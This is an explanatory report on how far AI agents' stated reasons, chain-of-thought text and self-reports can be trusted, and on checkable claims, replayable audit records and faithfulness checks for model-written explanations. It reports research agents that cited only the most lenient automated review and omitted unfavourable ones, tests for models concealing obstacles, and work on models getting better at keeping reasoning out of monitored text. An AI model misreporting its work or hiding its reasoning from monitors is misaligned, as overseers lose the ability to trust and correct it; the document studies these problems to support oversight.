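Repeated runs can account for the randomness. An engineer who doubts that low disk space influenced the storage agent's decision could run the agent 50 times with the original disk reading and 50 times with a half-empty disk, using simulated tools so that it deletes nothing. If it proposes the deletion 46 times with the full disk and 45 times with the half-empty one, disk space made little difference, whatever reason the agent gave. The result would still only show the agent's tendencies under those conditions, and could not prove what happened inside the model during the original run.

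### Reasoning written before the action

A supporter of the agent's account could accept all this and reply that people ask for the account too late. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Because the model uses this text to reach its answer, it ought to be better evidence than a justification written later.

An agent's written reasoning has some value as evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, called such reasoning a unique opportunity to look for signs that a system intends to misbehave, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Mayne and colleagues reached the same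 conclusions when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

Newer work is less encouraging about the future. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative. The first is solving problems without writing the reasoning down, which gives a model less need to write out the decisive step. The second is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which would let a model leave something out.

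The study found that models get better at unwritten reasoning as basic training makes them better at predicting text, and after some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text that other models wrote can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI describes the two abilities as imperfect stand-ins for what it wants to know, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, some faster than expected.

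The decline may not be inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that makes a model's reasoning a better guide to its behaviour. The method uses no feedback from any particular monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade one. It largely restored models whose reasoning had become uninformative. In models that had not been damaged first, it improved predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. The paper also collects examples of leading systems whose answers or actions conflicted with their visible reasoning.

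Explaining a decision requires more reliable reasoning text than monitoring does. A security team that reads an agent's reasoning for signs of trouble benefits if the text is informative most of the time, because a false lead takes an hour to investigate. A company that sends a supplier the reason for a decision makes a claim about one case, so text that is usually informative is not good enough. Anyone who uses the reasoning should store the agent's version with it, as F3 does for the held payment, and repeat the tests after every upgrade, because results for one version may not hold for the next.

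### Agents' reports of their own work

Agents' accounts of what they have done can also go wrong. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* covers a study in which agents spent up to six days on questions from unpublished research papers. The agents could send their drafts to several automated reviewing tools. In their final reports, they cited the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. On one paper, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance in ten rounds of revision. The human experts rejected both papers.

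This use of the lenient review misleads by omission, which is hard to notice. A reader who followed a link from the agent's report to the log would find the review exactly as cited, and would have to look at all the reviews to see the problem. The rule against leaving out anything that would change the meaning covers this case, but an automatic check of each sentence against its source does not.

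Developers now look for such behaviour directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists a regular test for whether a model conceals or misrepresents an obstacle that stopped it from finishing a task. Companies that use these agents can at least check reports about results more easily than reports about reasons. If an agent writes that it has backed up a database, someone can look for the backup, but they can't check the agent's motive in the same way.

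### Quoting the agent

A summary can follow the rule against invented reasons and still give the wrong cause. Someone could copy the agent's stated rationale, "disk space was low", from the record, link it to the right field and pass every check, even if the agent would have proposed the deletion with plenty of space free.

The agent's stored rationale may be false, which affects every approach. A template that puts the rationale after "because" will repeat it whether or not it is true. A writer reconstructing an explanation for a lay reader may use it because it sounds human and answers the question. Another model summarising the trace can easily change "the agent wrote" to "the agent decided". Even a system that presents only checkable claims must specify which claim it is checking, since a reader can confirm in seconds that the agent wrote the rationale without learning whether it is true.

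The remedy is to keep the sentence within its evidence:

| Sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The agent gave low disk space as its reason." | The stored text |
| "Low disk space makes this agent more likely to propose deletions." | Repeated runs with different disk readings |
| "The agent proposed the deletion because disk space was low." | Repeated runs of this case, and tests of the other likely causes |
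| "The controller refused the deletion because the backup was 41 days old." | The recorded rule result, or one replay |

Most companies will only ever have enough evidence to show what the agent wrote. Its words can still be a useful clue, as when it proposes to pay a supplier it has just called possibly fraudulent. A quotation should come with a note of which version of the agent wrote it, whether that was before or after the action, what question the agent was answering, and whether anyone has tested the statement.

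This caution is unnecessary for the controller's explanations. The controller's rules produce the decision, so a single replay can confirm the reason.

That holds only while the controller applies explicit rules. Suppose a company lets a language model judge whether a clerk's note of a phone call counts as "independent confirmation" under PAY-7. The record still shows the rule as "met" or "not met", but part of the decision now depends on a model's judgement. A replay may give a different result, and any reason the model gave is a stated rationale, like the agent's. The record should therefore mark which results came from a fixed test and which came from a model, so that people writing explanations don't present a model's stated reason as the known cause of a decision.

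## The case for checkable claims in place of prose

The accounts agent's remark that the supplier "may be fraudulent" is hard to use because nobody knows what would make it true. It might mean that the supplier is on a list of known fraudsters, that the invoice looks odd, or nothing specific. If the agent had filled in a field such as "supplier on the fraud list: yes", the controller could have checked the claim against the list.

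Some designers think every agent should explain its decisions as a set of typed claims, which are statements in fixed fields with a limited range of values. They want software or an auditor to compare each claim with a source the agent doesn't control. They would allow prose alongside the claims, but no decision could depend on it.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue on theoretical grounds that an explanation of AI advice is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the advice. Earlier experiments on whether explanations improve decisions made with AI advice had produced inconclusive results. Fok and Weld add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation looks like. Compliance with payment rules is easier to verify because a log either contains a confirmation or doesn't.

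### An explanation as a form

Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* that software already checks the format of an agent's tool call, so a payment without an amount will fail, but the reason attached to the call can be any text. Their system requires the agent to submit a form with each call. The server treats everything on the form as untrusted and compares it with facts it holds itself.

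| Field | The agent's claim | Independent fact | If the claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The purpose of the action | A certificate of what the user asked for | Deny |
| Tool | The tool it will use | The server's register of tools and the list allowed for this task | Deny |
| Policy basis | The rules and permissions that apply | The current policy | Deny; review if the claim is missing |
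| Expected effect | The operation, target, limits and destination | The call itself, the tool's known behaviour and the user's request | Deny |
| Risk | Low, medium or high | The server's own rating | Review if the agent's rating is lower |
| Context | Any untrusted material in use | The server's record of that material | Deny |
| Evidence | Hashes of the request, policy and call | Hashes of the current versions | Deny if out of date; review if missing |
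| Uncertainty | High or low | None | Review if high; no effect if low |
| Summary | Free text | None | No effect |

Suppose the company had asked the accounts agent to pay invoices of up to $60,000. For amounts, the server requires

actual amount ≤ claimed limit ≤ limit in the user's request.

For the $48,200 payment, a claimed limit of $50,000 passes. A claim of $45,000 fails because the payment is larger, and a claim of $75,000 fails because the company never authorised that much. If the agent named PAY-9 as the applicable rule, the server would deny the call, so the mistaken explanation about the payment's size could not pass as a claim. The agent could put "may be fraudulent" only in the summary.

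The server can check only part of what the agent reports in the context field. If the agent had an email from the supplier in front of it and leaves the email off the form, the server can detect the omission. The agent can also state whether the email influenced it, but the server can't check that, so the answer doesn't affect the outcome. The form therefore doesn't explain why the model chose the action. Zhu and Wang accept this because they want to establish whether the action fits the request and the rules. An executive who asks why the agent proposed the payment will still get no answer.

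### Allow, review and deny

The server allows a call only if every claim matches and the tool is not high-risk. It denies the call if a claim contradicts a critical fact. All other calls go to review, including calls to high-risk tools where every claim matches and calls where the server can't find a fact it needs.

The claim check is only one of three. Ordinary authorisation decides whether the agent may do this kind of thing at all, and effect controls examine what the action would change. With the order allow < review < deny, the final decision is the most restrictive of the three:

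final decision = max(authorisation, claim check, effect controls)

A maximum can't be lower than any of its parts, so an explanation can never widen the agent's permission, and the agent gains nothing by writing persuasively. If PAY-7 sends the payment to review, even a perfect form won't prevent the review, but a false claim can turn it into a denial.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) applies the same principle to approvals. The system that hosts the agent takes its facts from the authoritative database, so the agent can't satisfy a policy by asserting that the customer has already agreed. A real confirmation can be used only once, for one exact proposal. Under PAY-7, the controller would check the confirmation log even if the agent wrote "the supplier confirmed the new account".

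In Zhu and Wang's design, a review produces a draft that can't execute. When someone approves the draft, the server has to load the current facts and decide again, because the supplier's details or the policy may have changed since the review. They have not yet tested this step.

### Tests of the form

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios, made up of 17 variants of eight tasks such as creating an expense or exporting records. In 96 of them a claim or the action contradicted a critical fact, and the right outcome was a denial. They compared the full check with three weaker ones:

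| Check | Contradictions allowed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| The explanation contains some text | 60 |
| The agent has filled in the form correctly | 55 |
| The main claims also match the call | 35 |
| The claims match all the server's facts | 0 |

Requiring a form made little difference by itself. Nearly all of the improvement came from comparing the form's contents with something else, so the "structured explanations" a vendor advertises may help little without such a comparison.

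The zero is less impressive than it looks because Zhu and Wang derived the right answers from the same rules that their program implements. As they acknowledge, the result shows that the program follows its specification. They have not released the code. Both are affiliated with Accentrust, which maintains software that the system is designed to work with, and they disclose this as a potential competing interest.

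Results with live models were weaker. Four models filled in forms for 12 invented tasks, twice each, and the outcome matched the specified one in 71 of 96 attempts. After the models received feedback and tried again, the count fell to 66, because three attempts improved and eight got worse. When the researchers planted an error in the form and asked for a correction, 19 of 32 attempts succeeded. A later version of the checker rescored the saved forms, and the three counts became 70, 65 and 17.

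The models behind these averages performed very differently. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B got all 24 first attempts right, while the much smaller Nemotron 3 Nano got seven right and failed the rest mostly because its forms were malformed. DeepSeek V4 Flash was right whenever it answered, but eight of its 24 calls failed at the provider. Stronger models would probably fill in the form more reliably, but this was an easy version of the task because the prompt supplied the current facts, which an agent at work has to find first.

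The failures were at least safe, since the system never allowed the action in the 64 attempts where it should have been denied. But each malformed form can become a case for a person to check, so a company whose agent fails a quarter of the time will soon have a long queue of harmless payments waiting for review.

Zhu and Wang also adapted 23 proposals from a public banking benchmark, 12 of which didn't belong to the user's task. Without the full check, all 12 would still have gone to review because the banking tools were high-risk. The full check denied them and reported the mismatch. It prevented nothing extra in this test, but a reviewer would have learned what was wrong instead of only that the tool was risky.

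### Proofs in place of reasons

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further by requiring each tool call to come with a mathematical proof that it respects an agreed contract. The proof is written in a language that a small program can check. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but checking it is easy, much as checking a solved puzzle is easier than solving it.

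In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip. The contract caps spending at €2,000, allows the passport to go only to the consulate and requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the required statement is false, the agent cannot prove it, and the booking fails. The agent requests a rating twice and gets a 5 both times. It then finds and books a hotel rated 8.

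The checker works without any information about the commission. This is the approach's appeal for an auditor, because the proof is equally valid whether the agent was honest, confused or working for someone else. The published example gives a plain-language reason for each rejection, but these reasons are annotations for human readers, and the system doesn't rely on them.

However, the proof is only as good as the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms. Some terms also have no formula. The hotel ratings come from a language model with a fixed prompt, and the contract treats them as true. A proof can therefore establish with certainty that the model rated the hotel at least 7, but not that the rating is accurate.

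### Records that an auditor can replay

Typed claims are most useful to an auditor if they survive in a record that someone can test later. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes an evidence record with six parts:

- the full chain of delegation, from the person who gave the authority to the agent that used it
- the decision, including any changes the controller made to the action
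- the policy clauses that produced the decision
- a report from each enforcement system on whether it carried out its part
- identifiers that link the record to related ones
- a cryptographic seal.

The record of the held payment has counterparts for most of these but no chain of delegation. An auditor can see that agent version 2.8 proposed the payment, but not who authorized the agent to pay suppliers.

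Replaying a decision from such a record can also expose a tampered controller. If a tampered controller had released the payment in D-1047, a replay under PAY-7, version 3, would still give a hold, which would contradict the record. This works only if the seal on the records doesn't depend on the same controller.

In the author's own tests on 1,000 synthetic workflows, reconstructions from incomplete sets of records never left out an action that had taken place. A second test, run 2,000 times, deleted one random record from a sealed log. Linking each record to the one before it exposed 88.2% of the deletions. The missed deletions were at the end of the log, where no later record remained to reveal the gap. Adding a regular signed note of the latest record raised detection to 100%.

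In *Faramesh* (2026), another design for controlling agents, replay reruns only the authorisation decision. It explicitly excludes the agent's reasoning and changes nothing in the outside world. A company can therefore also use replay to test a new rule on old cases. If it were considering lowering the PAY-9 threshold from $50,000 to $40,000, it could replay last year's payments and count how many more, including D-1047, would have needed a second approver.

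*The Log is the Agent* (2026) includes the model in its replays by saving each response under a hash of the request and returning it when the same request comes up again. In strict mode, the replay stops at the first event that differs from the original run. An engineer can use this to find where a run went wrong, but it can't show that the model would give the same answer again, because the replay doesn't query the model.

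Reported success rates for replay are high. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reports a 100% match in reconstructing the decisions behind 7,500 actions. Here too, the developers tested their own system, and they covered only harmless actions that it had carried out. The test excluded refusals and holds, which people ask about most.

A perfect match also has limits as evidence. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) replayed the logs of small agents trained by reward on simple control tasks. The replays confirmed what had happened in each run, but Liu stresses that they can't establish whether the recorder was honest or why an agent made a decision. Liu also extracted rules from the logs. The agents' rule sets overlapped considerably, yet in new situations the agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, no better than chance. An agent can pass one kind of audit and fail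 another, so a report that calls an agent "auditable" should specify what the auditor checked.

### Six audit questions

Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, compares a rich decision record with an ordinary log. Brain API is a controller that receives a goal, lists several ways to reach it, removes those that policy forbids and picks the best of the rest. It stores all of this in a "decision artifact". The rival is the log of an admission controller, which accepts or rejects one proposal at a time. Chernov asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone:

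| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the controller admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was there an option that complied with policy? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor re-derive the decision? | Yes | No |

On average the artifact answered 6.0 of the six questions and the log 2.0. But Chernov wrote the questions, and three of them concern alternatives, which an admission controller never receives. Those three would hardly arise for the held payment, where the controller judged a single proposal. The questions also omit things an auditor would certainly ask about. A sample artifact from the prototype answered all six even though it didn't record the surrounding circumstances and mentioned the policy version only in an error message.

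Answering the last question takes no judgement. Chernov recomputed ten decisions from their artifacts and got the recorded choice every time. The calculation picks the highest-ranked option that the artifact marks as having passed the policy check. It does not recheck those marks, so if the controller had wrongly passed an option, the recomputed decision would repeat the mistake.

Chernov tested the policy check separately, on rules and verdicts that other people had published, and it matched the verdicts in all 42 cases. This is better evidence than the six questions. But the first version of the rule format, which compared one field with one value, could express only 3 of 49 published policies, because most of them concern every item in a collection. An extended version could express 28. On a second set of rules, which governed access, it could express 8 of 35 conditions. If the reason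 for a decision doesn't fit the available fields, a designer has to extend the format or leave the reason out.

### A reproducible score from unchecked claims

A system can have typed claims, fixed rules and perfect replay and still give wrong answers. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, studied this in malware triage, the first sorting of suspicious program files. A language model reads technical evidence about a file and writes a list of claims. Each has one of 11 categories and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed formula then gives the verdict:

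score = sum of (category weight × severity multiplier)

Suppose the model outputs two claims about a file, that it may try to survive a restart (weight 2.0) at severity 4 (multiplier 1.25) and that it contains a network address (weight 1.0) at severity 3 (multiplier 1.0). The score is (2.0 × 1.25) + (1.0 × 1.0) = 3.5. With the thresholds Choi set for the model GLM-5.2, a file is benign below 3.025 and malicious from 6.05, so this one is suspicious. If the model had assigned the first claim severity 3, the score would have been 3.0 and the file benign, and replaying the record would have reproduced that verdict just as exactly.

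Choi recomputed 9,456 stored verdicts, and all of them matched. But nobody had checked whether the claims were correct, and the claims changed from run to run. When Choi ran three models ten times on a sample of 59 files, the claim method gave the same verdict every time for only 50% to 86% of files, depending on the model and file type.

The claims also lowered accuracy. When Choi gave six models the same evidence and asked them simply to label each file, all six did better than with the claims and formula, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. The formula and its categories may partly explain the gap, and an older model, since withdrawn by its provider, did better with claims. Even so, a company can't assume that breaking a judgement into typed parts will improve it.

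Storing the claims let Choi apply a different scoring policy to old cases without calling a model again, even for two models that are no longer available as services. About half the labels differed under the two policies, which is useful to know before adopting either.

MARS and Zhu and Wang's form both use typed claims, but only the form compares them with independent facts. In MARS, the model's reading of the evidence goes into the formula unchecked. A field such as "signs of fraud: severity 4" in the payment record would have the same weakness. It would look more rigorous than "may be fraudulent" but be no better supported.

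### Readers who can't use fields

The obvious objection to checkable claims is that an executive doesn't want to read `"PAY-7": "not_met"`, and a supplier waiting for a late payment can hardly be expected to. The research so far doesn't answer this objection. Zhu and Wang tested no human readers, and Chernov leaves it to product builders to provide clear explanations for operators.

Supporters reply that software can generate prose from the fields, using fixed templates or a language model. The executive would still get the same two or three sentences, but if a sentence and a field disagreed, the field would be treated as correct. This rule is sensible for the controller and the auditor, who both see the fields. It does little for an executive who reads only the prose, so the prose has to be accurate too.

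Checked claims can also make readers too confident. Zhu and Wang warn that a reviewer may trust a "verified" form even when the server's facts are wrong. They recommend that review screens prominently show the limits of the action and any failed checks, and that companies measure how often reviewers approve unsafe actions instead of how much they trust the system. For the held payment, "verified" should appear beside a particular claim, such as the absence of a confirmation in the log at 09:14:06, and never beside the whole explanation. Claims that no available source can settle need a separate label.

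For people outside the company, what a claim says matters more than how it is formatted. A supplier can't open the confirmation log or replay PAY-7, so a hash or a rule number is useless to them. But they can check a sentence like "we have no confirmation of the change to the account ending 7741" against their own files. If they never asked for a change, they will know that someone else requested it.

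## Whether plain language stays true to the record

A company could save weeks of template writing by giving a language model the decision record and asking for a paragraph. Whether that is safe depends on how often the paragraph departs from the record. Whether the recorded reasons actually caused the decision is a separate question.

### Adding, dropping and distorting

A writer can add a reason that the record doesn't contain, drop one that mattered, or distort one so that it means something else. This invented summary of the held payment does all three:

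> On 12 November the controller held a $48,200 payment to supplier S-206. The supplier's bank details had changed two days earlier, and the controller suspected fraud. The hold also protected the company's cash flow.

The summary adds a cash-flow reason that is not in the record and distorts the agent's remark into a suspicion of fraud. It also omits PAY-7 and the missing confirmation.

Two fractions capture most of this:

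support = claims in the text that the record supports / all claims in the text

coverage = decisive recorded reasons that the text keeps / all decisive recorded reasons

A recorded reason is decisive if it belongs to a set of facts and rules that is enough to produce the outcome, but would not be enough if any one of them were missing. The held payment has one such set: PAY-7 requires confirmation of changed bank details, the details had changed, and no confirmation was on file.

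| Claim in the summary | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| The controller held a payment on 12 November | Supported (F2, F7) |
| The payment was for $48,200 | Supported (F4) |
| The payee was supplier S-206 | Supported (F4) |
| The supplier's bank details had changed two days earlier | Supported (F5) |
| The controller suspected fraud | Contradicted (F6, F8) |
| The hold protected the company's cash flow | Nothing either way |

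Support is 4/6 (67%) and coverage is 1/3 (33%). The executive's version of the explanation, which names PAY-7 and the missing confirmation, scores 100% on both.

Neither support nor coverage is much use alone. "The controller held a payment" has perfect support and no coverage. Padding can also raise support. Adding the invoice number, the account's last four digits and the time would raise the summary's support to 7/9, or 78%, without correcting anything. It therefore makes sense to calculate support for the stated reasons separately. Here the record supports only one of the three reasons.

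The score also depends on how unsettled claims are counted. *LLMpedia* (2026) checks encyclopedia articles that a model wrote from its own knowledge, and sorts their claims into supported, refuted and insufficient, which means the evidence doesn't settle them. Its precision score is supported / (supported + refuted), which leaves out the insufficient claims. By that formula the summary scores 4/5, or 80%, and the cash-flow reason doesn't lower the score. *LLMpedia* also reports supported claims as a share of all claims, which is a better measure for explanations of decisions because every invented reason lowers it.

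Both measures also depend on how someone splits the text into claims. Suppose a summary states that the controller held the payment because it was for $48,200. A careless split produces two claims, that the controller held the payment and that it was for $48,200. The record supports both, so the sentence scores 100% even though the amount wasn't the reason for the hold. The split has dropped the causal claim, which is usually the part of an explanation that most needs checking. Under the annotation guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a split fails if it loses a causal, temporal or conditional relationship in the original sentence.

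### Narratives from execution traces

Vineis and colleagues measured how well a model's prose matches a much longer kind of record, an agent's execution trace. Their method, which marks what an agent treats as settled and what the evidence supports, leaves the writing until last:

1. **Normalisation.** Software converts the raw log into a standard list of steps and labels each entry as a user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response. This keeps the agent's own words apart from what its tools returned.
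2. **Requirements.** A language model splits the user's goal into small requirements that someone could check one at a time.
3. **Extraction.** At each step, a model proposes which requirements the agent now treats as settled and what evidence there is for them. Every proposal needs a pointer to an entry in the trace.
4. **Validation.** Fixed rules discard a proposal if its pointer leads nowhere or to the wrong kind of entry. An agent's reflection, for example, can't count as evidence from the environment. A requirement with no valid pointer stays open.
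5. **Reconciliation.** More fixed rules compare behaviour with evidence and compile a structured report.
6. **Narration.** A model turns the report into prose, under instructions to refer only to items in the report.

A pointer can lead to a real entry in the record that doesn't support the claim, so an optional extra check tests whether the entry implies the claim. Vineis and colleagues don't describe a fixed check of the finished prose.

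The researchers ran the method on 548 traces. Three agents had each attempted 116 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and two of them had also answered 100 questions each from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several sources. For comparison, they gave the same model a raw trace and asked it to explain what the agent had done. In a third arrangement, a model filled in the whole structured report in one go before the usual narrator wrote it up.

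| | Full method | Model fills in the report at once | Model explains the raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between the report and a human reference | 0.816 | 0.061 | No report |
| Narratives that people judged unfaithful to the trace | 0 of 32 | 4 of 31 | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Narratives that people rated positively overall | 97% | 55% | 31% |
| Failures, out of 548 traces | 0 | 14 | 99 |

Annotators created the human reference by reading the trace and filling in the same structure. The match score is the share of their entries that the generated report got exactly right, so one wrong mark or pointer makes the whole entry count as wrong. This strict scoring probably makes the reports that scored 0.061 look worse than they are. People judged 27 of the 31 narratives based on those reports to be at least partly faithful. The full method scored 0.816, which means almost a fifth of the entries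 were wrong or missing, and its average fell to 0.644 on one of the three agents.

The 46% figure matters most for a company because most people would try direct prompting first. Readers might not notice the problem, since the same evaluators gave 73% of the directly prompted narratives a positive rating for completeness.

A failure meant that the model had not produced the requested text after 20 attempts. Some traces, with their instructions, exceeded 250,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the limit on the researchers' free plan. A larger limit would fix some of the failures. But the quality ratings excluded the failed cases, which tended to be the long and complicated ones, so the ratings may overstate how well direct prompting works.

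The evidence is narrow. Of the 548 traces, people rated narratives for only 32, which came from 12 questions. All the tasks were question answering, so none involved actions such as paying an invoice or deleting a backup. One small model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, wrote all the reports and narratives, and a frontier model might explain a raw trace much better.

A decision record is also far easier to summarise than a trace. The record of the held payment has only ten fields, and the controller has already done the equivalent of steps 2 to 5 by recording which rule failed and on what facts. A model would probably distort it much less often than 46% of the time. The same order of work still applies, with something other than the narrator settling the content before the narrator chooses the words.

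### Checking a narrative and sending it back

A company can also let a model write first and then check the text for mistakes. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tests this on a source closer in size to a decision record. In the paper, a model predicts outcomes such as whether a student will pass an exam, and SHAP, a standard technique, scores how far each input pushed a prediction up or down. A language model, the narrator, then describes the four most influential inputs in at most ten sentences.

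In a second call, a language model read the narrative and extracted each input's rank, value and direction of influence. A simple rule, rather than the model, compared these with the SHAP table and reported any mismatch, and the narrator then revised its text.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of narratives marked unfaithful fell from 30 out of 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. He and Martens chose to start with the worst of four batches by an older model, so 30% is not a typical error rate. Most models improved little with extra rounds. When the researchers allowed ten rounds in a similar experiment, accuracy rose quickly in the first two and then levelled off.

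In one case, the table showed that a lack of family support had, surprisingly, pushed the prediction towards passing, but the narrator wrote that it had counted against the student. Changing the record to fit common sense is especially worrying when explaining decisions, because people are most likely to ask about a decision when the reason is surprising.

Polishing the style also made the narratives less faithful. When He and Martens added another model solely to improve the flow of the text, it sometimes suggested grouping similar inputs, which changed their apparent importance, or reversing an influence so that the story made more sense. At the end, 28 of the 100 narratives were still marked unfaithful with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 with Mistral Medium 3.1. A company that checks an explanation and then asks a model to make it friendlier should check it again.

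The quality of the feedback also mattered. In one case, the narrator was told only that an input's value was wrong, and it failed to fix the error in any round. Telling the narrator the right answer helped DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in particular, which finished with 5 unfaithful narratives instead of 14.

The checker made mistakes, mostly false alarms. When a narrative calls one influence "slight" and another "minor", models disagree about which ranks higher. A majority vote among five models reduced Claude's remaining cases from 3 to 1. It made DeepSeek's results worse in three of the five designs, apparently because DeepSeek was better at the extraction than the other models.

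This checker also can't find some errors. If a narrative gives no figure for an input, the scoring treats the missing value as correct, so "many absences" passes where "12 absences" might fail. The checker also compares only rank, direction and value, so a high faithfulness score doesn't cover other kinds of claim. One published narrative about a football match includes the claim that a team's 22 fouls hurt its player's chances of an award, "likely reflecting poor discipline". The researchers present the narrative's ranking as clear and correctly extracted. But a SHAP table can't support a remark about discipline, so the remark is an invented reason by the standard for decision records.

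### A true reason that leaves the reader stuck

Omitting a reason can do as much harm as inventing one. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone makes it ineligible. A language model explained that the assets were too high and cited the correct regulation, but did not mention the home. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will still refuse it because of the home.

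Every claim in that explanation has support. Arunkumar V defines "recourse validity" to catch this failure. An explanation has recourse validity if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision while the person's request stays the same. When several sets of facts are each enough for a refusal, the explanation must cite at least one fact from every set. Citing just one of these sets is therefore enough only if it shares at least one fact with each of the others.

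The held payment had only one reason, but it would have had two if the invoice had been for $52,000 and only one person had approved it. PAY-7 would hold the payment because of the missing confirmation, and PAY-9 because of the missing approver. An operator who read only about the confirmation would call the supplier and then find the payment still on hold. Engineers who looked for decisive reasons by changing one fact at a time would find none, because the other rule would still hold the payment. Defining decisive reasons as members of minimal sets avoids this problem, and the explanation's coverage is then 50% if each rule contributes three reasons.

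Arunkumar V turned seven real rule sets into programs, including US rules on food assistance, housing and student aid, and used them to score 141,750 explanations from 20 models. Because the programs give an exact answer for any combination of facts, no person or model had to judge whether a change would work. When a refusal had several reasons, a single correct one was almost never enough in six of the seven rule sets.

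| Models, with ordinary instructions | Explanations with recourse validity |
|---|---|
| Open models, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% |
| Open models, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
| Frontier models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 | 92–99% |

These figures are for refusals chosen to have more than one reason. The frontier models did well, but their average fell to 84% on refusals with four or more independent reasons. Letting open models reason before answering raised the scores of four of them from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%.

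Adding one sentence that asked the model to name every rule that caused the refusal also helped. It raised the scores of all 14 open models that had been below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points, but made explanations longer and usually added a few irrelevant facts. Supplying the complete list of reasons worked even better for the three small models that Arunkumar V tested this way, which then averaged 95%. Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, fell from 97% to 58% when it saw only the request and the decision, without the text of the rules. A model may guess in the same way if the record names PAY-7 but the model can't read the rule's wording.

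Recourse validity is still a lenient measure, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even one it never suggests. Arunkumar V therefore also extracted the specific changes that explanations proposed and ran the rules on them. When three small models had to tell people exactly what to change, they usually proposed something usable, but those changes would have reversed the decision only 17% to 21% of the time. Among 13 models that wrote directly to the applicant, the success rate ranged from 8% to 56%. Nobody has checked the extracted changes by hand, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. For the held payment, the operator's next step should come from the failed rule and a tested procedure, even if a model writes everything else.

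For some refusals, no advice would help the applicant. In the three benefit systems, 45% to 86% of the refusals with several reasons depended on something the applicant couldn't change, such as immigration status. These percentages give every possible combination of facts equal weight, so they don't describe real applicants. Arunkumar V did not measure whether models tell applicants when they can't change the outcome.

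In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when models also made the decisions. Six open models applied written rules to cases about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball trades. A separate model extracted the claims in their reasoning without seeing the answers, and fixed rules checked them against the grounds each case required. Even when the decision was correct, the stated grounds were incomplete or inconsistent 40.2% of the time on average, and 24.8% for the best model. In one illustration, a model rightly rejects a claim under a policy, but it cites a missed deadline and overlooks a valid waiver. The claim should have been rejected because the policy didn't cover it.

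The 40.2% is probably somewhat too high, because the automatic method missed some complete justifications. When people reviewed 360 of its labels, it had recognised only 78.5% of the justifications they considered complete. The figure also comes from models' working notes rather than text written for readers. Even so, it suggests that a correct outcome is weak evidence of a good explanation.

The opposite mistake is to cite a fact that is true but did not affect the decision. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), frontier models used two tools to search for the smallest set of facts behind an automated gate's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 found exactly the right set in 58% of cases and often named one fact too many. Its success rate rose to 75% when it was instructed to remove any fact whose removal left the decision unchanged. For the held payment, a similar mistake would be to list the amount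 as a reason for the hold.

A writer can't recover a reason that the record never contained. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), for example, a series of checks examines an agent's tool call, and only the first check to reject it gives a reason. If the call would have failed two checks, a summary based on that log would name only one, even if the log supported every statement in the summary and the summary left out nothing in the log.

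### Models as judges of explanations

A company that can't have people read every explanation may use another model to grade them. How well this works depends heavily on the question and the information that model is given.

Vineis and colleagues compared a judge model with human evaluators. To assess faithfulness, the judge compared each narrative with the structured report from the full method, while people compared it with the original trace. The judge caught 14 of the 16 narratives that people considered unfaithful. The published agreement figures imply that it also rejected about 20 of the 70 narratives that people accepted. That may be acceptable for a first screening, since a false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time. The judge didn't check faithfulness against raw traces, so the study can't show how much the structured report helped.

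The judge did much worse on overall quality, where it identified only 11 of the 33 narratives that people rated poor. It gave positive ratings to 83% of the narratives that came straight from raw traces, while people gave them to only 22%. Fluent writing may have raised its ratings. It also missed 16 of the 25 narratives that people found lacking in essential information, so a judge of this kind is likely to miss omitted reasons.

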